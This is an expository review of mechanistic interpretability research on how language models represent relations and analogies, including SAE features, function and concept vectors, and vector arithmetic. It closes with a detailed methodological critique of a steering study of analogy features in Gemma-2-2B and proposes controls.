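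The "say a capital" feature specifies what kind of word should come next, which is not quite the relation capital-of. The Texas features specify the state, and the model could combine the two into "Austin" without any feature that joins a capital to its state. One could check this with a sentence such as "of all the world's capitals, her favourite is", which calls for a capital but gives no country. If the feature is equally active there, it represents a kind of answer rather than the relation.

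### Features for word-pair tasks in Gemma

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that never name the relation. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model has to infer from the examples that the relation is "opposite", much as in a four-term analogy. The main experiments used Gemma 1 2B, an early open model from Google with 18 layers.

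Earlier researchers had found that a single vector can carry such a task. They averaged the residual stream on the arrows over many antonym prompts and added the result to a prompt containing only "fast →". The model then answered "slow". Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to know which SAE features make up this task vector. Encoding it with an SAE gave more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant, partly because an average of many vectors is unlike the SAE's training data. They therefore started from those activations, θ, and adjusted them to minimise

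L = L_NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

One term of the loss measures how badly the model predicts the right answers when the researchers add the rebuilt vector, and the other is a sparsity penalty. Across several Gemma models, minimizing this loss removed 50 to 80% of the active features and kept the vector's effect.

Kharlapenko and colleagues call some of the remaining features task-execution features. On word-pair prompts, 89.8% of their total activation falls on the arrows, just before the answer. In ordinary text, the antonym feature is active on "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", before the second word appears. The published examples also include "both local and remote", "tropical and temperate" and "between fresh and traditional". Fresh and traditional are not opposites, so "contrasting pairs" may be a better label than "antonyms".

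When the researchers steered with one feature at a time, most features improved only one task. The exception was tasks that translate into English, which shared a feature. The lack of effect on other tasks suggests that the features are fairly specific. It is more informative than the improvement on a feature's own task, which is weak evidence because the procedure selected features for that effect.

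A second group, the task-detection features, is active almost entirely on the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "small". Removing them substantially reduced the activation of the matching execution features, although the link was weak for two tasks. But judging by the published examples, these features seem to detect a kind of word more than a task. One is active on "Bulgaria" and "Ireland" in news stories, and another on "sending" and "doing". A feature for country names can't distinguish a task that maps capitals to countries from one that maps people to countries.

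The execution and detection features come from SAEs on the residual stream. Kharlapenko and colleagues used other SAEs on attention outputs, and transcoders on the MLPs, to trace how one group activates the other. No single feature accounted for most of the model's performance. Keeping about 500 nodes, each a feature on one type of token, preserved 60% of the model's performance above the baseline with no nodes. When the researchers removed features only in layers 11 and 12, between 10 and 60 nodes were enough. These results support the idea that some features contribute to one particular relation, but the model relies on many of them to use that relation.

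### Relations as differences between words

Researchers also look for relations in the geometry of a model's vectors. Suppose that "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (1, 0), "king" at (0, 1) and "queen" at (1, 1). Then

woman − man = queen − king = (1, 0)

and the four words form a parallelogram. One side is the step from male to female, and the other, king − man, is the step from commoner to royal. If only the direction of a step is the same in both pairs and its length differs, the shape is a trapezoid.

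Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched for these shapes in Gemma-2-2B. They calculated the differences between all pairs of SAE decoder directions and grouped similar differences, expecting each group to correspond to a relation. The first search found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's layer 0 activations for word pairs with known relations. The vectors differed mainly according to word length.

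A made-up example shows how length can hide a relation. The first coordinate identifies the country, the second separates capitals from countries, and the third is the number of letters:

| Word | Which country | Capital | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Vienna | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Bern | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Vienna − Austria is (0, 3, −1), and Bern − Switzerland is (0, 3, −7). The differences have the same capital coordinate, but their cosine similarity is 0.66. Adding the Austrian difference to Switzerland gives (4, 3, 10). This is 6 away from Bern and 3.2 away from Switzerland, so the nearest word is Switzerland, the starting point. Without the third coordinate, the result is (4, 3), the same as Bern.

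In a real model nobody knows in advance which directions to drop. Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for directions v that make this ratio large:

vᵀBv / vᵀSv

B describes how the average difference varies from one relation to another, and S describes how much the differences vary within a relation. Word length does badly on this measure because, in the example, it varies a lot within each relation but differs little between the two on average. The change in length is −1 for one capital and −7 for the other, an average of −4. For the step from a country to its adjective, it is +1 for "Austrian" and −6 for "Swiss", an average of −2.5. Once LDA had removed such distractors, the real word pairs grouped much more clearly by relation.

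The paper's abstract presents these shapes as part of the structure of SAE features, but the clear result is for the model's own activations in one early layer. LDA also uses the relation labels to choose its projection. If there are fewer word pairs than dimensions (Gemma-2-2B has 2,304), the projection can form neat groups even from arbitrary labels, so the most convincing test would be on word pairs left out of the fit.

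An SAE also seems unlikely to have both a parallelogram and a relation feature for the same words. If it has features for Austria, Switzerland and capital-of, it can rebuild "Vienna" as Austria plus capital-of without a Vienna feature, so there is a relation feature but no parallelogram. If it has a separate feature for each of Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, the four can form a parallelogram, but the relation exists only as a difference between two features. As in feature absorption, the sparsity penalty favours one specific feature over two shared ones, so an SAE with enough features would tend to learn one for each city and none for capital-of.

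### Later results, and why "opposite" is different

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, removed distractors without fitting anything to the relations. Earlier work had identified attention heads in Llama-2-7B that copy the meaning of a word and others that copy its exact spelling. Each head reads certain information from a vector and writes it to the residual stream, and the product of two of its weight matrices, O and V, describes this step. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 best meaning-copying heads:

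L = Σ O_h V_h

They applied L to each word's vector before doing the arithmetic, which raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. In this space, Athens − Greece + China has Beijing as its nearest neighbour. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when given five examples. The spelling-copying heads worked better for changes of word form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Keeping only 256 of the transformation's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy, so the useful information occupies a fairly small part of the model's activity.

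Adding a fixed vector can't turn every word into its opposite. If adding a vector r to "hot" gives "cold", adding r to "cold" should give "hot" again. Adding r twice then changes nothing, so r must be zero, and "hot" and "cold" would have the same vector. A fixed vector could still work if every pair were ordered the same way, for example from a plain word to one with a negative prefix, as in "likely" and "unlikely", but it would then represent negation rather than "opposite".

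Claude's antonym features are compatible with this argument because they can act as an instruction to find the opposite, rather than as a step from one word to another. Later layers can then carry out that instruction differently for "small" and "hot". A search for parallelograms would miss such a feature, although it may be the most useful kind for an analogy.

### Where the relation is in a four-term analogy

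Several studies of analogy start from the model's activity, whereas a reported analogy circuit in Gemma-2-2B starts from SAE or transcoder features. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They dropped analogies that relied on facts the model lacked, and those it could complete without the first pair, for instance if "1984 is to" was enough to produce "George Orwell". The second filter addresses the problem with "Paris is to France as Berlin is to", where "Germany" is a likely answer even without the first pair.

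To find out which words mattered, Lee and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to one earlier position at a time, over about a fifth of the layers. Blocking "Persuasion" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle-to-upper layers reduced accuracy noticeably. By those layers, the model may have already combined the first pair into the vector at "Jane Austen", so the last token no longer needed to attend to "Persuasion".

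They then tested whether this vector contained the relation by inserting it into a new prompt. The prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to" followed by the vector. If the model continued with "author of", the relation counted as present. This happened much less often for analogies that the model had got wrong, but facts about the individual words were present whether the model had got the analogy right or wrong.

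The test may overstate what the vector contains, because the new prompt includes "Persuasion". The model could identify Jane Austen from the vector and then infer her relation to the novel. A fairer test would also insert a "Jane Austen" vector from a sentence that doesn't mention the novel. If the model still output "author of", the original vector need not have contained the relation.

Lee and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers. They first replaced the first pair with one that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had solved. This corrected 32 to 38% of the errors, depending on the model. For the rest, they copied the vector at the second word, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of "as", which corrected another 26 to 38%. In some cases, the vector at the second word apparently already contained the relation, but that information had not reached "as".

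The second figure is probably somewhat high, because it comes from the best of many combinations of layers. A control would be to copy the vector from an analogy with a different relation. If a vector from "composer of" corrected as many authorship questions as one from "author of", the improvement would have little to do with the relation.

Another experiment used whole stories, each paired with an analogous story that shared few of its nouns and a distractor that shared many. A simple classifier identified the analogous story from the model's activations with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B. But the classifier could have learned to choose whichever story shared fewer nouns with the original. Unrelated stories with equally few shared nouns would be better distractors.

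Lee and colleagues also matched words between two stories by the similarity of their vectors. In one pair, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose correctly, more of these matches were with the analogous story than with the distractor. Matching words this way is closer to Gentner's account of analogy, in which each element of one situation corresponds to an element of the other. These correspondences are also harder to capture in an SAE feature, because the evidence is a set of matches between many positions.

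### Heads that represent a relation and heads that produce the answer

A relation may also be spread over several attention heads. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) compares two ways of finding the relevant heads in Llama 3.1. One of them, activation patching, is used to find heads that affect the answer. The researchers replace the examples in an antonym prompt with mismatched pairs, "house → cold" and "eagle → small", then restore one head's output from an intact prompt and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. Adding the outputs of the heads with the largest effect gives a function vector, much like the task vectors in Gemma.

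The other method looks for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on how the prompt presents it. For each pair of prompts, it measures how similar a head's outputs are, then correlates these similarities with a table that has a 1 where the two prompts share a relation and a 0 where they don't. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the outputs of the three heads with the highest correlations a concept vector.

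Function vectors depended heavily on the format of the prompt. For example, antonym and category questions produced similar vectors when both were multiple choice. Concept vectors were more stable, with an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. They could also represent the right relation when the model's answer was wrong. However, Opiełka and colleagues found no stable vector for "previous" and "next". The model represented these relations differently in lists such as weekdays than in arbitrary sequences of symbols.

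In a follow-up with seven relations and four models, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found almost no overlap between the two sets of heads. The top 20 lists had between zero and four heads in common. The team also built antonym vectors from three kinds of prompt and added each to a new prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French word. The table gives the tokens that gained the most probability, in percentage points:

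| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The function vector therefore transferred the language or layout of its source along with the relation, while the concept vector always favoured the English antonym. Function vectors generally had larger effects when the formats matched.

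These results make it risky to choose a relation feature by a single test. A search for features that are active on every presentation of "opposite" could find something like a concept vector, while a search by steering could find something like a function vector. The Claude experiment changed the language but kept the same kind of question, so it doesn't show whether the antonym features would also work for multiple choice. But a feature can both represent the relation and affect the answer, since concept vectors do steer the model.

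A single SAE feature could represent a relation even if the relation is spread over several attention heads. The heads add their outputs to the same residual stream, so the input to an SAE applied after all of them includes their sum. If that sum has a consistent direction for antonyms, the SAE could learn that direction as one feature.

### A mapping that becomes one vector in a small model

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a very small transformer learns an analogy as a single vector. Its data has two groups of made-up items with the same pattern of relations, much as planets relate to the sun as electrons do to the nucleus. A special token f stands for "the counterpart in the other group". The model trains on the relations within each group and on most of the counterparts, then has to predict the counterparts left out of training.

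The model first memorised the facts, then learned to combine two relations in a row, and only later learned the analogy. By then it had arranged the two groups in similar shapes. The token f attended to the source item and copied its vector, and adding f's own vector gave roughly the counterpart:

e_target ≈ e_source + f

With this arrangement, an SAE could learn the direction of f as a relation feature. But the training data made this arrangement likely by giving the mapping its own token, which ordinary text rarely does. The default settings give only ten counterpart pairs and hold out 10% of them, so each run tests a single pair. Learning also failed when there were too few kinds of relation or when the researchers held out 90% of the counterparts.

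Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same process in Gemma-2-2B and 9B, using a prompt that described two small groups and asked for a counterpart. In the later layers, the right answer became more likely as this quantity fell:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

A_ij is 1 for counterparts and 0 for other pairs, so E is small when counterparts have similar vectors. It doesn't measure whether they differ by the same vector. E would be high if counterparts all differed by one long vector f, and low if they differed by short vectors in random directions. Gemma-2-2B's activity in layer 21 does look aligned when plotted, which gives the account some support. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational.

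### Whether one feature could stand for a relation

The hardest case for an SAE is a relation that exists only in how two things fit together. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose an account of how models might represent such structure. Each thing is a filler, each position it can occupy is a role, and the model's vector is a sum of filler–role pairs:

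h = W vec(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table of products. Combining the filler (1, 2) with the role (1, 0) puts (1, 2) in the first column and zeros in the second. The role (0, 1) puts the filler in the second column instead. "Vec" turns the table into a single list, and W and b convert that list to the model's coordinates. "The linguist will see the student" becomes linguist ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + student ⊗ object. Swapping the linguist and the student gives a different vector, although the words are the same.

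This account explains why vector arithmetic works. If two sentences differ only in their subject, subtracting one representation from the other cancels everything else and leaves W vec((f_1 − f_2) ⊗ r_subject). Making the same substitution in another sentence gives the same difference.

It also predicts what an SAE should contain. Zhang and McCoy constructed SAEs from their fitted equation, with one feature for each filler–role pair, such as "linguist as subject". This gave 159 features for sentences with 77 occupations in two roles and 5 verbs. The constructed SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average, and their features matched the intended pairs about as well as those of SAEs trained with the correct answers. None of these features stands for a role on its own. By analogy, an SAE could have features for "Paris as capital" and "Tokyo as capital" but no separate feature for capital-of,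 which would be present only in what the two features share.

Whether the shared part could be a feature depends on the fillers. Write each filler as the average m of all fillers plus its own difference d_i. Then

f_i ⊗ r = m ⊗ r + d_i ⊗ r

The part m ⊗ r is the same for Paris, Tokyo and every other capital. If the fillers have length 1 and their average m has length 0.6, this part makes up 36% of the squared length on average, and an SAE might well learn a feature for it. If the fillers average to zero, there is no constant part, and the SAE can learn only the specific pairs. Zhang and McCoy could not have found such a feature with their sentences, because every sentence has a subject and the constant part would go into b. Ordinary text mentions capitals only occasionally, so the constant part would be present only some of the time, as a feature is.

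Even this feature would be about the role "capital". Two pairs in one vector make the problem clear:

Paris ⊗ capital + France ⊗ country + Berlin ⊗ capital + Germany ⊗ country

The order of a sum doesn't matter, so the same vector would also represent Paris as the capital of Germany. The model could avoid this by using separate roles for the two pairs, or by keeping the pairs at different tokens. In the second case, an SAE that reads one token at a time can detect "Paris as capital" at one position and "France as country" at another, but the link between them may exist only in the attention from one to the other.

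Zhang and McCoy used the filler–role equation to predict how a model's activity should change when the subject changes. In three models, inserting the predicted activity had almost exactly the same effect as inserting the real activity, with correlations above 0.999. But fillers had 128 dimensions and roles had 4, enough for W to give each of the 82 words an unrelated vector in each role, so a good fit doesn't show that "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" have anything in common. The equation also generalised to pairs left out of training, which is better evidence that they do. The roles were grammatical positions that the researchers specified by hand, so applying the account to capital-of is an extrapolation.

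Models may also represent relations in other ways. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) sorts most proposals by whether they bind vectors with matrices, with tensors (as Zhang and McCoy do) or with references from one token to another. A matrix could represent "opposite", which adding a fixed vector can't. If "hot" is (3, 1) and "cold" is (3, −1), a matrix that reverses the sign of the second coordinate turns each into the other. The relation would then be in the model's weights, and an SAE would have no constant direction to find unless the model also had a separate signal for when to apply the matrix, which Claude's antonym features could be.

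Researchers can also train an SAE to have relation features. *AlignSAE* (2025) uses labelled examples and an added loss to tie each relation to its own slot, and then swaps relations by editing the slots. After training, each relation mainly activates its own slot, so a single SAE feature can represent a relation when trained to do so with labels. The paper compares the slots with the model's own activity, where the relations are much less distinct, so it doesn't settle whether an ordinary SAE would have found the relations without labels.

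## Testing whether analogy features affect the model's answers

A transcoder can have a feature labelled "analogies" even if the model does not use it. To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers can steer it while the model completes an analogy. Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B* (self-published, March 2026), using prompts such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to". They conclude that four features with comparison labels together carry out relation transfer. The steering did change the model's answers, but the study lacks the controls needed to connect that change to relation transfer.

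### Attribution graphs

Alagbe and colleagues found their features with attribution graphs, which show how active features lead to a particular answer on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs from four kinds of node: active features, prompt tokens, likely output tokens, and error nodes for what the transcoders fail to reconstruct. An edge from a feature is its direct contribution to a later node, including any contribution carried between tokens by the fixed attention patterns. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.

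Suppose that a Berlin feature adds 2 to a "say Germany" feature, a feature for countries adds 1.5 and a feature for cities subtracts 0.5. The total input is 3. To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs and scale the incoming edges so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. If "say Germany" then supplies 0.6 of the input to the output token "Germany", the path from the Berlin feature has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. A node's influence is the sum over all such paths. With N as the table of scaled edges, this is

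B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Because the signs have been removed, a feature that works against the answer can also have a high influence. The graph is too large to read in full, so the last step is to rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, usually 80%.

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoders may compute the same output differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs on 20 prompts by removing each feature and measuring the effect on later ones. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graph, which is good but leaves plenty of room for error. One layer after a change, the real model and the graph's version of it responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over later layers.

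Those checks used cross-layer transcoders. Alagbe and colleagues also describe their transcoders as cross-layer, but *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's transcoders for Gemma-2-2B as per-layer, meaning that each feature writes only to its own layer's output. Per-layer graphs are more repetitive as a result. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features in a per-layer graph that were all about Copenhagen, while the cross-layer graph had the same information in layer 1 only. A high count of shared features in a per-layer graph may therefore include many repetitions.

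### Five prompts and their shared features

Alagbe and colleagues made graphs for five prompts. Three prompts were about capitals and began "Paris is to France as", followed by Berlin, Rome or Tokyo. The other two were "Doctor is to hospital as teacher is to" and "Fish is to water as bird is to". After pruning, each graph had between 905 and 1,071 nodes. The team found 510 features in at least three of the graphs and 180 in all five, which they call a shared circuit for analogical reasoning.

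The 180 shared features include feature 5793 in layer 5, which Neuronpedia labels "analogies", and feature 13766 in layer 8, which it labels "analogies or comparisons". Alagbe and colleagues stress that they weren't looking for either. They found the shared features before looking up the labels, so the labels did not affect which features made the list.

However, the prompts have much more in common than analogy. Five of their eight words are always the same: "is", "to", "as", "is" and "to". A feature for any of these words would appear in all five graphs if it had enough influence. Several of the shared features have labels such as "the word 'to'" and "the phrase 'it is to'". Four of these appear 10 times across the five graphs, which matches the two uses of "to" in each prompt. Feature 5793 appears 11 times, as one would expect of a feature for the cue phrase "is to", though the study doesn't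 report which tokens it was active on.

Some of the features that recur most are unrelated to analogy. A layer 4 feature labelled "code snippets and license agreements" appears 22 times, twice as often as feature 5793. Alagbe and colleagues suggest that it responds to formal, template-like text. That is plausible, and it would make recurrence weak evidence that a feature is about analogy.

They compared the analogy graphs with graphs for "The capital of X is" and report that features 5793 and 13766 were not among the top recurring features for that prompt. The prompt doesn't contain "is to" either, so a feature that responds to that phrase would also be missing from the top features.

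A lower influence score seems to mean more influence. The highest score in every graph is between 0.8000 and 0.8002, almost exactly the pruning threshold of 0.80, which suggests that the scores are running totals down the ranking. Feature 13766 has the lowest score of the 13 listed, 0.533, yet the study calls it one of the most influential recurring features, which fits this reading. If the scores are running totals, the average of 0.590 for feature 5793 means that nodes ranked at or above it account for about 59% of the total influence.

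The study's layer table is also incomplete or wrong, because its entries add up to 50 features, not 180. The other 130 could be in layer 7 or layers 14 to 25, which the table leaves out, but that would be hard to reconcile with the statement that the earliest layers have the largest share. The steering results don't depend on the total, since they involve only a few of the shared features.

### What happened when the features were suppressed

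The study reports 159 steering runs on seven prompts, the original five and two more from a larger set. Its tables and summary account for 157 of them. Most of the runs suppressed one or more features and recorded the first token of the new answer. These are the main results for the original five prompts, with the model's normal probability for its answer in the first row:

| Suppressed | Berlin | Rome | Tokyo | Teacher | Bird |
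|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Germany (97.3%) | Italy (97.4%) | Japan (99.0%) | school (48.6%) | air (11.7%) |
| Feature 5793, "analogies" | Germany | Italy | Japan | school | air |
| Feature 11651, "the word 'to'" | Berlin | Rome | Tokyo | school | water |
| Four features with comparison labels | France | France | France | be | fish |
| Five features for the wording of the prompt | empty | empty | empty | to | to |
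| All nine of these features | : | : | : | : | : |

Suppressing the "analogies" feature alone changed none of the five answers, while suppressing a layer 0 feature for the word "to" changed four. This suggests that the model depends more on the word "to" than on anything specific to the "analogies" feature.

The four features with comparison labels are features 5793 and 13766, feature 2141 in layer 5, and feature 13344 in layer 9. Individually, they changed the answer in only 2 of 20 runs, both on the bird prompt. Together, they changed all five answers, and the three about capitals all became "France". Alagbe and colleagues call this the study's most informative experiment. They argue that the model retained "Paris is to France" but could no longer apply the relation to Berlin, and that the four features therefore implement relation transfer.

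The study counts a feature as necessary if suppressing it changes the first token, a test that can miss large effects and count trivial ones. On the Berlin prompt, the probability of "Germany" could fall from 97% to 55% and the feature would still count as unnecessary. On the bird prompt, "air" had a probability of only 11.7%, so a slight change could put another word ahead of it. In this part of the study, the first token changed in nine of the 45 single-feature runs. In three of those nine, the new word was "sky", which the study lists as an expected answer, and in a fourth, "school" became "classroom".

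The same measure may also explain why the study concluded that confident answers have more backup routes in the model. For each prompt, Alagbe and colleagues also suppressed the features on the strongest paths through the graph, mostly in late layers. Eight of ten were necessary on the bird prompt, compared with one of nine for Berlin. But a less confident answer is easier to overturn even if it has just as many backup routes. The pattern is also weak without the bird prompt, since three of ten features were necessary both for Tokyo, at 99.0% confidence, and for the teacher, at 48.6%.

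### Other explanations for "France"

"France" is the only country in the three prompts about capitals. If steering weakened the model's information about Berlin but left it predicting a country, "France" would be an obvious answer. The model could also be copying. The prompt ends in "is to", and the last time those words appeared, "France" came next. Language models have attention heads that continue repeated phrases this way, so the model could repeat "France" whenever steering disrupts something else it needs to answer correctly.

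The other two prompts don't fit the study's explanation well. If the model had kept the first pair and lost only the ability to transfer its relation, it should have answered "hospital" for the teacher and "water" for the bird, but it answered "be" and "fish". "Water" appeared in another run, when the researchers suppressed the "to" feature, which has no comparison label. By the study's reasoning, that feature would also play a part in relation transfer.

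The answer "be" suggests a more modest explanation, that the four features may help the model recognise the format of a four-term analogy. "The teacher is to be" is ordinary English, so the model may have stopped treating "is to" as part of an analogy and started treating it as the beginning of an infinitive. Recognising the format would still contribute to the answer, but the features could do that without representing the relation between the terms or applying it.

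Feature 5793 is present in the graphs for capitals, workplaces and habitats, so it could not specify which relation applies. Alagbe and colleagues take this generality as evidence of a "relational reasoning primitive", but the feature could at most signal that there is a relation to transfer. The model would need to get the capital-of relation from somewhere else, such as the vector at the second word, where researchers have looked for it in patching studies.

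### How the four features were chosen

Alagbe and colleagues used labels to choose which shared features in layers 5 to 9 to suppress, selecting those whose labels mention analogies, comparisons or relations. The resulting change in the model's answers seemed to confirm the labels, but nobody knows what would have happened if they had suppressed four features with other labels.

The labels also vary more than the group's name suggests. Feature 2141 is labelled for comparisons using "well-known public figures". The full label of feature 13344 is "phrases suggesting uncertainty or comparison between two things", shortened in some of the study's tables to "comparison between two things". A feature that mainly responds to uncertainty might affect an answer for different reasons than one that responds to comparison.

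The experiment lacks a control in which four other active features from the same layers are suppressed at the same strength. Without one, it can't separate the effect of suppressing comparison features from the effect of suppressing any four active features. Suppressing several features at once changed the answer in 26 of 27 runs. The one exception, which involved four features on a prompt about a puppy, shows that suppressing four features doesn't always change the answer. But those four came from that prompt's own graph, so they aren't a matched control.

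The study has controls for single features. It suppressed features that were strongly active but not on the main paths through the graph, and reports that 12 of 13 left the answer unchanged. However, the table has only 12 rows, and 11 of them show no change. Two of the 12 are the study's own analogy features, 13766 on the teacher prompt and 5793 on the bird prompt. A third, in layer 5, is labelled "profanity and comparisons", so it seems to qualify for the group of four.

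Alagbe and colleagues see no contradiction, because a model can do without one feature and still need the group it belongs to. That is possible, since other features could make up for its loss. However, the same result can't be evidence both that irrelevant features have no effect and that feature 5793 is a redundant part of the analogy circuit. Also, the study's lists of main-path features for the five prompts have 49 entries, none from layers 1 to 15, so the method for finding important features did not select any of the four.

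The study also tried to produce answers by boosting a feature. It counts 5 of 11 attempts as successes, including "Germany" after "Madrid is to Spain as Berlin is to". The model would very probably have given that answer anyway, and the study doesn't report the model's answer without the boost. In two other successes, the model answered "Italy" for Rome and "Japan" for Tokyo while the same layer 20 feature was boosted. The feature can't have determined the country in both cases, so these runs provide almost no evidence of relation transfer.

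### The strength of the steering

When Alagbe and colleagues suppressed a feature, they probably did something much stronger than setting its activation to zero. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the documentation for the tool they used, the default method multiplies the feature's vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the model's activity. A second setting multiplies all strengths. The study used a strength of −20 and a multiplier of 4, which would give a total strength of −80.

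The study gives typical activations of 7.4 to 11.1 for the shared features in layer 5. If feature 5793 has an activation of 10, subtracting 10 removes its contribution, but subtracting 80 leaves the equivalent of −70, which never occurs when the model runs normally. The tool also seems to apply the change at every token, including those where the feature was inactive. For the layer 0 features, with activations of 1.5 to 6.4, the change would be 12 to 53 times the natural activation. A layer 25 feature has an activation of 265.2 on the Rome prompt, so subtracting 80 would remove less than a third of it.

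The large size of the change makes the negative result for feature 5793 more convincing. All five answers stayed the same even when the feature was pushed that far, so the model can evidently give those answers without it. The positive result for the group of four is less convincing, because four oversized changes could interfere with much more than the features' normal function. When Alagbe and colleagues suppressed all the main-path features on a prompt together, the model produced "of of of of of" for Berlin and "1111" for the teacher. Suppressing the four comparison features probably did less damage, since "France" is a sensible word.

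Strong steering can still be informative if it produces a specific answer the researchers predicted. Hanna and colleagues repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B, which normally gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features to 10 times their original value. "Sacramento" became the top answer, at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. General damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento", because the word was not in the prompt. An answer that appears in its prompt, as "France" did, is much easier to reach by accident.

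### Whether activity predicts an effect

Alagbe and colleagues selected the four features using recurrence across prompts and Neuronpedia's labels, both of which mainly reflect when a feature is active. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found that such evidence predicts very little about what happens when someone changes a feature.

A feature can predict the model's answer without affecting it. Suppose that two features always have the same activation on ordinary prompts, and that the model's answer depends only on the second. The first feature then predicts the answer perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Testing more ordinary prompts would not reveal this, because neither activation ever changes without the other. A feature for "is to" and a feature that the model uses to complete analogies could be related in the same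 way.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary prompts show how the model's output changes only in the directions in which its activity naturally varies. If steering pushes the activity in another direction, then many possible models would behave identically on all the observed prompts and respond differently to the steering. The missing information has to come from the model itself, through the gradient ∇F, which measures how the output F would respond to a small change in each part of the activity H. The predicted effect of a change Δ is

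α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where E is the average over prompts. Computing it takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt.

They tested this prediction on residual-stream SAEs for four models, including Gemma-2-2B, with eleven kinds of task. One task gave two pairs of opposites and a new word, which is close to a four-term analogy. They removed single features and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the gradient was right in 91% of cases with any effect, while a linear prediction from the feature's activation was right in 22%. The second figure is below half because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and the activation method often predicted zero for features active only on earlier tokens. This matters for analogies because a feature on "France" or "as" could affect the answer several words later.

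Guo and colleagues also used each method to select groups of up to ten features, then removed the groups on new prompts. Groups selected by gradient had larger effects than groups selected by correlation in every combination of model and task. In Gemma-2-2B, however, another activation-based method, which allows for dependence between features, selected groups with slightly larger effects than the gradient did.

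The attribution graphs use gradients too, so the study of analogies did not rely on activity alone. But hundreds of features survived the pruning, and the study then used labels to choose which four to suppress together. Guo and colleagues' findings suggest that labels are a poor guide to that choice. They also found that when they steered features at five times their maximum observed activation, the gradient's predictions were wrong by more than half for most features. A change of −80 is about 7 to 11 times the typical activation in layer 5, so a gradient that predicts the effect of a small change well might be a poor guide to the effect of one this large.

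### A better test

The first improvement would be to suppress the features on prompts that are not analogies. All the steering runs in the study used analogies, so none of them can show that an effect is specific to analogy. A few matched prompts would separate the explanations:

| Prompt | Expected answer | What a change after suppression would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of | Germany | The features affect knowledge of capitals, with or without an analogy |
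| France is large. Berlin is the capital of | Germany | If the answer is "France", the model falls back on a country already named |
| The aim is to win as the plan is to | a verb | The features affect how the model handles the phrase "is to" |
| Madrid is to Spain as Berlin is to | Germany | If the answer is "Spain", the fallback depends on the first pair |
| Paris is to French as Berlin is to | German | The effect extends to another relation |

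Relation transfer would require the answers to change on the analogies and stay the same on the first three prompts. The new relations should include some that don't involve places, such as "hot is to cold as big is to", and each relation should have many prompts. The model should also be fairly confident of the normal answers, so that a change is informative.

The random sets should have the same structure as the original group: two features from layer 5, one from layer 8 and one from layer 9, all active on the prompt and with similar activations. The researchers would suppress them at the same strength and at the same tokens. The chance of getting a result like the original by picking features at random is then

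p = (1 + number of random sets with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random sets)

If none of the 199 sets were as effective as the comparison features, p would be 0.005. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, so running 199 sets on five prompts would take a little over four hours. A second batch could also match the sets by their predicted effect, using the gradient. If those sets also changed the answer to "France", the change would not depend on the features' labels.

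The strength should start at a natural level. The library that Hanna and colleagues describe can set a feature to a chosen value at a chosen token, so researchers could first halve the activation, then set it to zero, and only then try negative values. They should also record probabilities instead of only the top answer. A suitable measure is

D = log p(Germany) − log p(France)

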